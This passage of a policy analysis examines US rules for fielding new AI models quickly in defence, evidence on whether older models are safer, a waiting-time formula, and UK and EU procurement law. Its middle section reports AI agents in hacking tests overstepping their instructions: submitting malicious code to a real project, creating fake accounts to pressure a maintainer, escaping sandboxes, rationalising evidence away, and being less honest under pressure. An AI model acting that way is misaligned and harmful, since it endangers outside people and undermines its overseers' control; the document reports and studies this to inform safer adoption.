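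The law gives much less protection to tests of what a model does. It requires realistic operational testing before a major weapon goes into full production, but that requirement doesn't cover chatbot subscriptions. Most other testing rules are Pentagon policy. The strategy's wording might even extend the board's power to the directive on autonomous weapons, which is also policy. The laws on competition and truthful pricing still apply, as does a losing bidder's right to protest.

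Congress wrote some AI oversight into the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, so the board cannot waive it. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the act provided for a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a governance subcommittee. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed, and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

Michael receives the monthly progress reports on the priority projects and also oversees the board that waives rules for them, so the board answers to an official whom Hegseth expects to move quickly. The strategy does not require the board to include anyone from the testing offices. It also does not require the board to publish a summary of its waivers, as civilian agencies must for high-impact AI.

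### "Without delay" in NSPM-11

President Trump extended the aim of fielding new models quickly beyond the Pentagon on 5 June 2026, when he signed NSPM-11. Its "without delay" instruction applies to every body with a national security role. It also ordered an update to buying processes by 3 October, which is meant to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff.

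Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month. The published text contains no such deadline, and the accompanying White House fact sheet refers only to "rapid onboarding". A classified annex was due by 3 September and could contain one, but Kane and Chaudhry have more likely attributed the January deadline to the June memorandum by mistake. The difference matters most for intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon. Hegseth's strategy does not bind them, and if the memorandum sets no deadline, nobody can show that they missed its goal.

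NSPM-11 also requires more checking than the January strategy did. National security agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test it rigorously. By 3 October, the Pentagon, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard testing methods for review. A computing roadmap was to include a test range for national security AI, if Congress funds it. The Pentagon must also make its policies consistent with the memorandum, which ought to soften Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment.

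Readers disagree about how much weight these passages carry. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes separate comments from two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

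Small Wars Journal, a military affairs publication, notes that the memorandum dropped its predecessor's multi-layered review before deployment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for hearings on the rush to adopt AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

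### GenAI.mil against the clock

GenAI.mil is the best public test of the 30-day rule. It serves a workforce of three million and launched with Google's Gemini a month before the rule existed.

Google came closest to the target. In April 2026, GenAI.mil users got full access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which commercial customers had received in February. In Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, said military users were "only eight weeks behind". Eight weeks is almost twice the 30-day limit, but those users had already had a preview version for several weeks. If a preview counts as deployment, Google may have met the deadline or just missed it.

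OpenAI took much longer. The Pentagon announced the partnership on 9 February. Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* that, in June, an OpenAI official expected the product in early July. ChatGPT Mil opened on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. According to Vincent, it ran on GPT-5.4 at first, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work said staff would "soon" have GPT-5.6, by then the company's latest model. METR had logged GPT-5.4 by 10 April, so the model was at least 143 days old when ChatGPT Mil opened. Civilian agencies had been able to use its successor, GPT-5.5, since late April.

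Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had the longest wait. The company signed its agreement in December 2025, and the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* set a target of early 2026. Hegseth said in January that Grok would go live "later this month". It arrived with ChatGPT, seven months late. The Department of War announcement did not name the version, so outsiders cannot calculate its lag.

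| Model | Public release | On GenAI.mil | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (launch version) | Version not stated | 9 December 2025 | Unknown, and before the rule |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (update) | February 2026 | April 2026, after a preview | About 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 | By 10 April 2026 | 31 August 2026 | At least 143 days |
| GPT-5.6 (update) | By 31 August 2026 | Promised "soon" on 31 August | Unknown |
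| Grok for Government | Version not stated | 31 August 2026 | Unknown, but 7 months after the promised date |
| Claude | Several versions | Planned, then dropped in the Anthropic dispute | None |

No model in the table clearly met the 30-day target. The sample is tiny, but the gap between Google and OpenAI may be because Google was updating a product the Pentagon had already approved, whereas OpenAI was bringing in a new one. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official called preparing a model for the platform "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, keep track of users' security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the NSA looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out.

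Dahut attributed Google's speed to serving government customers from its commercial cloud rather than from physically separate data centres. That is a sales claim, but it is consistent with the complaint that separate government editions cause delays. The Pentagon chose to keep ChatGPT separate because it handles controlled unclassified information.

The rule also has a weakness as a buying criterion. A bidder can promise to deliver a new model on the day of release, but much of the delay comes from work that the government does or requires. Scoring suppliers on speed will not shorten an NSA review. Thirty days is plausible for updates to a product already on the platform, and the wait for GPT-5.6 was the first good test of that outside Google. For new suppliers, the record suggests closer to seven months.

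GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users in April and 1.5 million in June, according to officials' counts reported by DefenseScoop (2026). The total was almost 1.7 million at the start of July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, and the Pentagon still put it at just over 1.7 million on 31 August. By late September, more than two million people had used the platform in one week, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Growth nearly stopped, then jumped within weeks of ChatGPT and Grok being added, so having a choice of models probably attracted users, although the end of the summer holidays may have helped.

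Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, gives a smaller number for committed users. Some of the others may have used it only because they were told to. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called the growth "organic", but *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Hegseth's launch message, in which he expected every member of the department to log in and use AI daily. The launch was abrupt, and a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" made at least one senior Army official's office wonder whether it had been hacked.

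By April users had also built more than 100,000 AI agents on the platform, with a tool that requires little coding experience. Each agent relies on an underlying model. If the Pentagon replaced that model within 30 days of every new release, often only an agent's builder could notice that it had started behaving differently, and many builders have no technical training.

### The demonstrations due in July

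GenAI.mil is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the January strategy. The others are Swarm Forge, which tests ways of fighting with and against AI; Agent Network, which builds agents for battle management; Ender's Foundry, for simulation; Open Arsenal, which aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years"; Project Grant, on deterrence; and Enterprise Agents, for office work. Hegseth gave each project a single leader and six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold a first demonstration with its intended users.

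Kane and Chaudhry wrote on 18 August that the department had missed the July deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. Their claim cannot apply equally to all seven projects, because demonstrations of weapons work could be secret and GenAI.mil was plainly in use long before July. On 31 August the Pentagon described Grok's arrival as another "major milestone" in its AI strategy, but this is progress on GenAI.mil and does not show progress on the other six. Monthly progress reports go to Michael and the deputy secretary, and the strategy does not require the Pentagon to show them to anyone else.

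### The argument over the deadline

Supporters point to the rivalry with China, where, as Kliger put it, the government has a "really tight collaboration" with industry. They also note how slow the normal process is. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the rule, say a single authorization takes 12 to 18 months and cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported one taking less than six months. In GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says it can take as long as two years, by which time the model is out of date. His office is testing AI agents that write the compliance documents.

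The hawks are partly right. At one doubling every four months, the length of tasks that the best models can complete grows about 2.3-fold over ChatGPT's 143 days and only 1.2-fold over 30, so the longer wait is a real loss for programming or network defence. Critics answer that spreading a technology widely matters more than getting it first. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on how states gain an advantage more by spreading a technology through their institutions than by inventing it. On that view, units that use a two-month-old model well are better off than units that ignore a new one. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, also gives the hawks' best argument for speed, which is that it may be too late to redesign training and supply around AI once a major war begins.

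Supporters add that using old models can lead to deaths. According to Steckler, an official at the agency that runs Maven said that computer vision had raised the number of targets it could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. Faster processing may protect troops under fire, but these figures don't measure accuracy, and misidentified targets can lead to strikes on the wrong people. The latest public accuracy figures are from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Nobody outside the programme knows whether newer models have narrowed that gap, and a better language model would not necessarily improve the part of Maven that analyses images.

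Hegseth's strategy also rests on the idea that the military learns more from using AI than from reviewing it on paper. He wanted AI in operators' hands, with feedback "within days not years". This is persuasive for office work. In one Pentagon example, a Defense Logistics Agency laboratory cut the time needed to draft work statements from weeks to hours, and a person who knows the job can tell whether such a draft is any good. Feedback from combat is much worse, because the staff who approved a strike may never learn that it hit the wrong building. OpenAI and Pentagon officials say they do not want models on GenAI.mil used for combat, which makes the platform a sensible place to learn by doing, but the 30-day rule is not limited to GenAI.mil.

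Kane and Chaudhry's central objection is that a 30-day deadline leaves too little time to learn where a model fails. They expect operators to distrust such a model and work around it, but they also fear that operators will defer to its fluent, precise answers. Both can happen, because people who do not know where a system fails cannot tell when to doubt it. Their example is the Patriot missile system, which had decades of testing behind it when it shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. A later review found that when the system's assumptions stopped holding, its operators had no means of questioning its output.

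Two million users in a week is some evidence against the prediction that people would distrust the models, at least for desk work. It doesn't ease the worry that people will defer to them too much, and might add to it.

NSPM-11 specifies who must write the testing methods, so the critics' further complaint that it named no office to carry out its assurance work and directed no money to it is a little too strong. But the memorandum does not specify who will run the tests each time a model changes. The office responsible for AI assurance in practice has lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order, and the independent testing office, already cut by half, has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Barrier Removal Board can waive rules but cannot provide the staff to do the work they require.

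The two camps are closer on security paperwork than their language suggests. Kane and Chaudhry say that removing many non-statutory barriers is long overdue, and they want provisional security approval to become the default for models that change often. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research centre, proposes that an ATO from any military or intelligence official should normally apply across the services, with continuous attack testing and a list of excluded missions. It rejects an earlier Defense Innovation Board proposal to skip all compliance work before authorization, because nobody can undo a leak of sensitive data.

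The remaining dispute is over the check on whether the model does its job. Kane and Chaudhry would keep that check as a separate requirement, however fast security approval becomes, and Steckler likewise wants testing modernized, not eliminated. The check does not fit into 30 days if testers first see the model on the day of release, but it might if they see it earlier. The 30 days of voluntary early access in the June executive order, added to Hegseth's 30, would give testers about eight and a half weeks. That is enough for most retests, but only if testers use the early access to check more than the model's hacking ability.

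## Whether an older approved model is safer than a new one

While testers spend those eight and a half weeks with a new model, staff keep using the old one. The extra time protects people only if the old model is safer. Recent test results suggest that this is true of some developers' models but not others. It is easy to assume the old model is safer because it has passed its reviews and staff are used to its mistakes.

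### What other users find first

The best reason to wait before adopting a new model is that its first users do some of the testing. In July 2025 an update to Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to post racist and antisemitic comments, including one in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Days later the Pentagon included xAI in its four AI awards, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. An agency that installed every update on the day of release would have passed this one on to its staff, while waiting a week would have let it learn of the problem first.

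The Grok episode is weaker evidence for relying on older approvals than it appears. An update to an existing product introduced the fault, so approval of an earlier version would have protected an agency only if it had pinned that version. Waiting also helps only buyers who act on what they learn, and the posts were already public when the Pentagon made the award. In the Pentagon's defence, Grok did not reach GenAI.mil until more than a year after the award.

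Offensive posts are also among the easiest faults for the public to spot, whereas nobody outside a benefits office would notice a model leaving medical evidence out of its summaries.

More dangerous faults took longer to emerge in Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic released to selected organisations in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running it through hacking exercises the following month. On 28 July, about seven weeks after the release, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

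Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the filters that normally block hacking requests were off.

Two days after the institute's discovery, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its own models had broken into outside systems during exercises. It first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. By September it had instead concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real, and it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of a problem this severe. A cautious buyer would have learned after seven weeks that something was wrong, but would have waited about three months for a reliable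 explanation. By then Anthropic had built a successor, Mythos 5.1.

Older models had similar incidents. In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In August 2026, Anthropic also found that it had missed a January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The finished Opus 4.6 had been on the market for most of the time in between. An older model may have no known incidents only because nobody has searched its logs.

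### How newer models behave

Anthropic's newer models have done better than Mythos 5 in tests of this kind. In November 2026 the company released Mythos 5.2 and reported that it was less inclined to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an AI agent. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) says the improvement was measured in controlled tests. An agency that approved Mythos 5 in the summer and then refused updates would have missed this improvement.

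The British institute compared more models, from two developers, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target. They started each model partway through an exercise, after its earlier attempts had failed, and counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The table lists each developer's models roughly from oldest to newest.

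| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
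| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

In these results, a model's age is a poor guide to how often it attacks. An agency that moved from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 would have seen the attack rate rise from 8% to 60%. A later move to Opus 5 would have lowered it to 1%. OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release.

The zero result for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might have attacked if the attack had been easier. An older model can look safe because it lacks the skill to do harm, and an agency that gives it better tools may remove that protection.

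Differences in how often models recognise tests make it harder to compare older and newer ones. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests. Test recognition may instead have made GPT-6 Astra look worse. In 89% of runs, its reasoning stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed nothing there was real.

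In Anthropic's own replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The British simulations had put those two newer models at 1% and 0.3%. Because the two tests gave such different results for the same models, neither set of rates can predict what would happen on an agency's network. The ranking is more trustworthy, because Mythos 5 did worst in both tests.

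Anthropic has some evidence that the improvement is real. When it added more alignment exercises to training, its models showed less biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. But it found no single cause for what went wrong with Mythos 5, so it cannot be sure it has removed the cause.

Newer models are not better at everything. Mythos 5.1 hardly ever attacked outsiders in the British simulations, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to make claims it knew were false when a customer's instructions asked for them. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files elsewhere, which Anthropic rated as low severity. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. For an office that summarises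 benefit claims, honesty under pressure probably matters more than conduct in a hacking exercise.

Rates of misbehavior also leave out how much harm each incident does. *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, explains that misaligned actions became rarer but that the model's greater capability made each one more serious. If a new model misbehaves half as often as an older one but does four times the damage each time, its expected harm is twice as high.

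Testers have to watch a new model work to find out whether it is safer than an older one. Interviewing it is quicker but will not settle the question. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record of the July incident, added facts showing that the software maintainer was a real person, and then either questioned each model or let it continue the task. Six of the seven models they tested this way often attacked in circumstances where, when questioned, they said that attacking would harm a real person. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to Mythos 5's notes, the model attacked in three of 25 runs.

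Nearly all this evidence comes from hacking exercises with the usual filters off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, the public edition of Mythos 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. Nobody has published a similar comparison of old and new models on government office work, where most federal staff use them.

### Known weaknesses and better-armed attackers

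Attackers have had longer to study an older model, a security disadvantage that no review can remove. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets past a model's refusals. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for generating jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. An agency that keeps the same model version for a year remains vulnerable to any jailbreaks discovered in that time, unless the supplier strengthens the filters around the model. Some of these jailbreaks will also work on the next model, but attackers have to find out which ones.

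Delay also affects the people who defend government networks. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to around 40 organisations, most of which were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic named only 12, so the full list of government users is not public. On 19 April Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency had the model, although the agency is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic weeks earlier. One source said others in the department were using it too. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through AISI.

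A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies, banks and power plants, did not have Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that CISA got full access in June, but that the White House had not yet told it how to use the model. Faster contracting would not have given CISA access sooner, because Anthropic decided who could have the model.

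Access to the newest models can also disappear quickly. In the same month, the US government used export controls to stop the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 almost as soon as they came out. An agency that had moved all its work to Fable 5 in the first few days would have needed its old model again. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the company later restored access to Fable 5.

Attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without permission from a company like Anthropic. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a network team receives a model that was new when officials began an eight-month purchase, an attacker may already be able to download one that is just as good and has no filters.

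Other closed models are also catching up with the restricted ones. A blog post, *It was in the system card*, quotes AISI's judgement that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had initial access, and was about as capable of this as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. AISI built its test networks with weaknesses common in real organisations, including outdated software. An agency with old systems should worry about these attacks before the faults of a new defensive tool, and can limit the harm from those faults by running the tool on a copy of its network.

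### How long to wait

A small model can make the trade-off clearer. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for any agency. Let V(t) be the value of adopting a new model t months after its release, compared with keeping the old one:

V(t) = b(T − t) − H·e^(−t/τ)

Here b is the extra benefit per month from the new model, and T is the number of months from its release until the agency replaces it. H is the expected harm from the new model's undiscovered flaws if the agency adopts it on the day of release. τ (tau) measures how slowly flaws come to light. After τ months, about 37% of the expected harm remains.

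Waiting slightly longer costs benefit at the rate b and reduces expected harm at the rate (H/τ)·e^(−t/τ). The best moment to adopt is when these rates are equal, which gives:

t* = τ·ln(H/(bτ))

This holds when H is greater than bτ. Otherwise, the benefit lost by waiting even one day exceeds the harm avoided, and the agency should adopt at once. At t*, the remaining expected harm is exactly bτ. The value of adopting is therefore b(T − t* − τ), so adoption is worthwhile only if T is greater than t* + τ.

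If b = 1, so that harm is counted in months of benefit, and H = 6 and τ = 2, the best wait is 2 × ln 3, or about 2.2 months. Adoption is then worthwhile only if the agency keeps the model until at least 4.2 months after its release. An agency that intends to switch at each numbered release, roughly every two and a half months, would do better to skip this model. Replacing it five months after release gives a net gain of 0.8 months of benefit, and replacing it a year after release gives 7.8 months.

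| Illustrative use | H | τ (months) | Best wait (months) | Adoption pays if T exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office drafting | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 months |
| Summaries of benefit claims | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.2 months |
| Targeting, with flaws that surface quickly | 60 | 2 | 6.8 | 8.8 months |
| Targeting, with flaws that surface slowly | 60 | 6 | 13.8 | 19.8 months |

For office drafting, a person reads each draft and a mistake wastes only a few minutes, so waiting even a month for a review loses more than it saves. For the benefits summaries, adopting after one month, in line with the Pentagon's 30-day deadline, loses less than half a month of benefit compared with the best waiting time. For targeting, adopting after one month loses the equivalent of about 29 months of benefit or more. A single deadline for every use is therefore hard to justify, even if the numbers in the table are wrong by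 a factor of two or three.

In the formula, H is the extra harm from using the new model instead of the old one. If the new model is safer, as Opus 5.5 seems to be compared with Mythos 5, H is negative and every month of waiting adds harm. An agency cannot know whether H is positive or negative without testing both models on the same work. The formula also takes τ as given, although τ depends on other people using the model. If every agency waits for the others, they will learn only about the flaws that private users find.

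That dependence matters most for targeting, because the public does not use chatbots to choose targets and will not find the flaws that matter there. If τ were 60 months in the targeting example, the best wait would fall to zero, but only because waiting would reveal almost nothing. Adoption would then be worthwhile only if the military kept the model for more than five years. The military's realistic choices are to do its own testing or not to use the model for targeting.

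In this formula, an agency's own testing shortens τ. If testers on the benefits project could find flaws four times as fast, reducing τ to half a month, the best wait would fall to about 1.2 months. Adoption would then be worthwhile for any model the agency kept until at least 1.7 months after its release, and the agency would no longer need to skip releases, provided the testing cost less than the benefit gained by adopting sooner.

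## How the United Kingdom and the European Union handle the problem

The best delay before adopting a new model under the waiting formula ranged from nothing for office drafting to more than a year for some targeting work, so a single deadline suits few buyers. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has set three deadlines for different types of purchase. The European Union has set no deadline, but its AI Act will require the supplier of a sensitive system to reassess it after certain changes, whenever they happen.

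### Three speeds for British defence buying

The UK's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 proposed splitting defence procurement into groups with different target times for signing a contract, and the government accepted the proposal. Crowell & Moring's *The Changing Face of UK Defence and Security* lists the target times. Naval Technology places AI in the fastest group, along with software and off-the-shelf drones.

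| Type of purchase | Examples | Earlier average | Target | Numbered models released within the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major platforms | Tanks, frigates, aircraft | 6 years | 2 years | About 10 |
| Modular upgrades | Communications, sensors, weapons | 3 years | 1 year | About 5 |
| Rapid commercial exploitation | Software, AI, off-the-shelf drones | None given | 3 months | About 1 |

Luke Pollard, a defence minister, gave the earlier averages in a written answer in October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). He gave none for the fastest group, so outsiders cannot tell how much time a three-month target would save. According to another Parallel Parliament page, also titled *Defence*, the MOD's specialists in buying new technology had signed about 650 contracts in an average of 31 days each, 47% faster than similar purchases. The similar purchases must therefore have taken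 about two months, already less than the target. The MOD chose the comparison and may measure from a different starting point, but the target looks easy to meet for small technology contracts.

In 2024 the previous government set default targets of three years for digital programmes and five for platforms, according to Street Guide's *Parliamentary Debate*. Ministers paired those targets with a new milestone, the "minimum deployable capability", or the least that troops could usefully take into service. The 2025 targets are much shorter, partly because they cover only the time until a contract is signed, and security review and testing come after that.

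The MOD's procurement targets depend on the type of product, and AI is sometimes part of a larger product. If the MOD buys a targeting model on its own, the three-month target applies. If the model comes inside a new sensor, the one-year target probably applies, and inside a new armoured vehicle it could be two years. The MOD also considers the supplier and the level of risk when it chooses a procurement route, which could slow a dangerous purchase. But the published three-month target for AI is the same for a drafting assistant as for targeting software.

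### What the MOD can show so far

The MOD launched the three groups on 1 April 2026, according to Naval Today's *UK targets faster contracting for warships, aircraft and uncrewed systems* (2026). Their funding depended on the Defence Investment Plan, which the government had first promised for 2025 but published on 30 June 2026. Forces News' *Want to be ready for war in 1,000 days?* reports that an industry leader described "paralysis" before the plan came out, and that some hopeful suppliers did not survive the delay. Faster contracting does little to help small companies if nobody knows what the government can afford.

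Naval Today also reports that more than 300 procurements have used one or more of the MOD's six "commercial pathways" since March 2025. These are ready-made buying routes, including one for digital technology. The figure doesn't measure how much time they save, and some of the purchases began a year before the three groups existed. In November 2025 Pollard declined to give a date for meeting the targets. In September 2026 an MP asked him what proportion of major platforms now reached contract within two years, and UK Defence Journal reports that he gave no figure.

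Parliamentary committees have mostly complained that change is too slow. Defence Online (2025) reports that the House of Commons Defence Committee found the defence industry "not yet configured for sustained collective defence", with shortfalls that included procurement processes. In November 2026, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee called for a "significant shift in the culture" of how the MOD buys new technology, including a greater willingness to take risks. The recommendations reported by Forces News cover uncrewed systems, small suppliers and skills, but not what the MOD should do when a supplier changes a model the MOD has already bought.

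Ministers have responded by promising faster procurement. On 1 December 2026 the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain would replace a "complacent peacetime model" of buying arms (The Straits Times, *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private finance*, 2026), though gaps in long-term funding remain.

### The Procurement Act 2023 and advice on AI

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 took effect in February 2025, replacing buying rules inherited from the EU. It covers much civilian and military buying. Its main new feature for AI is the competitive flexible procedure, which lets a public body design its own competition. A benefits office could shortlist five suppliers, run each one's model on claims the suppliers have never seen, negotiate with the best two and then invite final bids.

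The Act also lets a British buyer refine its award criteria before inviting final bids, if it said at the start that it might. When a better kind of model appears partway through the competition, the buyer can therefore adjust more easily than a US contracting officer who must amend a solicitation and risk a protest. The buyer still cannot make a change that would have kept an eliminated bidder in the competition, so it cannot use this right to add a new requirement.

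The Act limits large changes to a contract after it is awarded, but allows those that the original contract clearly provided for. A buyer who expects model updates can therefore write them into the contract. The Act also lets the MOD modify defence contracts to take advantage of new technology. For contracts worth more than £5 million, the buyer must normally set at least three performance measures. One of these could be an error rate, but the buyer chooses the measures and could pick response times instead. The Act is too new to have much of a record, as further provisions started only in January and April 2026, according to JD Supra's *UK Procurement law*.

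The UK government's advice on buying AI covers more of the technical side. Its *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise buyers to describe the problem and leave the solution open, avoid dependence on one supplier, and plan for the system's whole life. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) adds that teams should involve their commercial colleagues from the start. This advice is sensible, but it is not law, and a department does not break any procurement statute if it never retests an updated chatbot.

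### The EU's trigger for a new assessment

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, classes some AI systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, migration and access to public benefits. Before selling one, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new one. A change made after the system is on the market counts as substantial in either of two situations:

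- Nobody planned for it in the original assessment, and it affects whether the system meets the requirements.
- It alters the purpose for which the supplier assessed the system.

Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that recommends whether to approve claims, and the supplier promises that at most 5% of the recommendations will be wrong.

| Change | Substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier moves to a newer model under a plan in its original assessment, and errors stay within the planned limit | No | The supplier planned the change |
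| The supplier moves to a newer model without a plan, and the system still meets every requirement | No | Compliance is unaffected |
| The supplier moves to a newer model without a plan, and errors rise to 8% | Yes | The system no longer meets its accuracy requirement |
| The agency lets the system reject claims by itself | Yes | The purpose has changed |

An agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the supplier's legal duties, because the EU AI Act treats anyone who makes such a change as the system's provider.

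This trigger suits AI better than FedRAMP's change categories, which concern security, because it covers wrong answers as well as stolen data. But it has the same weakness as OMB's rule on significant modifications. The supplier has to test the new model to learn whether it needs an assessment, and a supplier that skips the test may honestly believe that nothing has changed.

The exemption for planned changes could allow quick updates without giving up control. A supplier could describe in advance how it will test each new model and what result would stop the update, and the original assessment would then cover every update that passed. The Act explicitly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, but it is less clear whether a supplier in 2028 can plan for a model that its developer has not yet built. A broad reading would let one vague sentence about future upgrades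 cover five years of new models, while a narrow one would require a new assessment several times a year. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the subject, and how this question is settled matters more for language models than anything in the definition itself.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the supplier carries out the conformity assessment itself. A new assessment therefore produces new documents and makes someone legally responsible for them, but it usually involves no outside tester.

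### Dates that moved

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in late 2025. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by 29 July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines first. At the recent pace, a developer will release about five more numbered models before December 2027.

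Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. In its 2024 form, the Act also required existing systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030. A company that sells a claims system in November 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design, so it has a reason to keep an old model running or to describe a new one as a minor update. If the newer model is safer, as some recent ones seem to be, the rule delays an improvement.

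### What the model clauses require after an update

Public buyers who do not want to wait until 2027 can put similar duties into their contracts. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a template written to support a network of public buyers. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes that the clauses are non-binding and a second template covers AI that is not high-risk.

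The template defines the AI system to include any new versions, so an updated model must meet the same requirements as the original until the contract ends. The supplier must keep its risk records current and send the buyer each new version without delay. After a substantial modification, it must also update the technical documentation and repeat the conformity assessment. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and again after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the audit, including a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but owes no fee if the audit finds the supplier broke its obligations.

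The definition of substantial modification closely follows the Act's. The European Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) had no exemption for planned changes, so a planned update that affected compliance would have counted as a substantial modification. The current version exempts planned changes, but suppliers must list them in the documentation, with signed and dated test reports. A buyer can therefore read the plan and object to it before signing.

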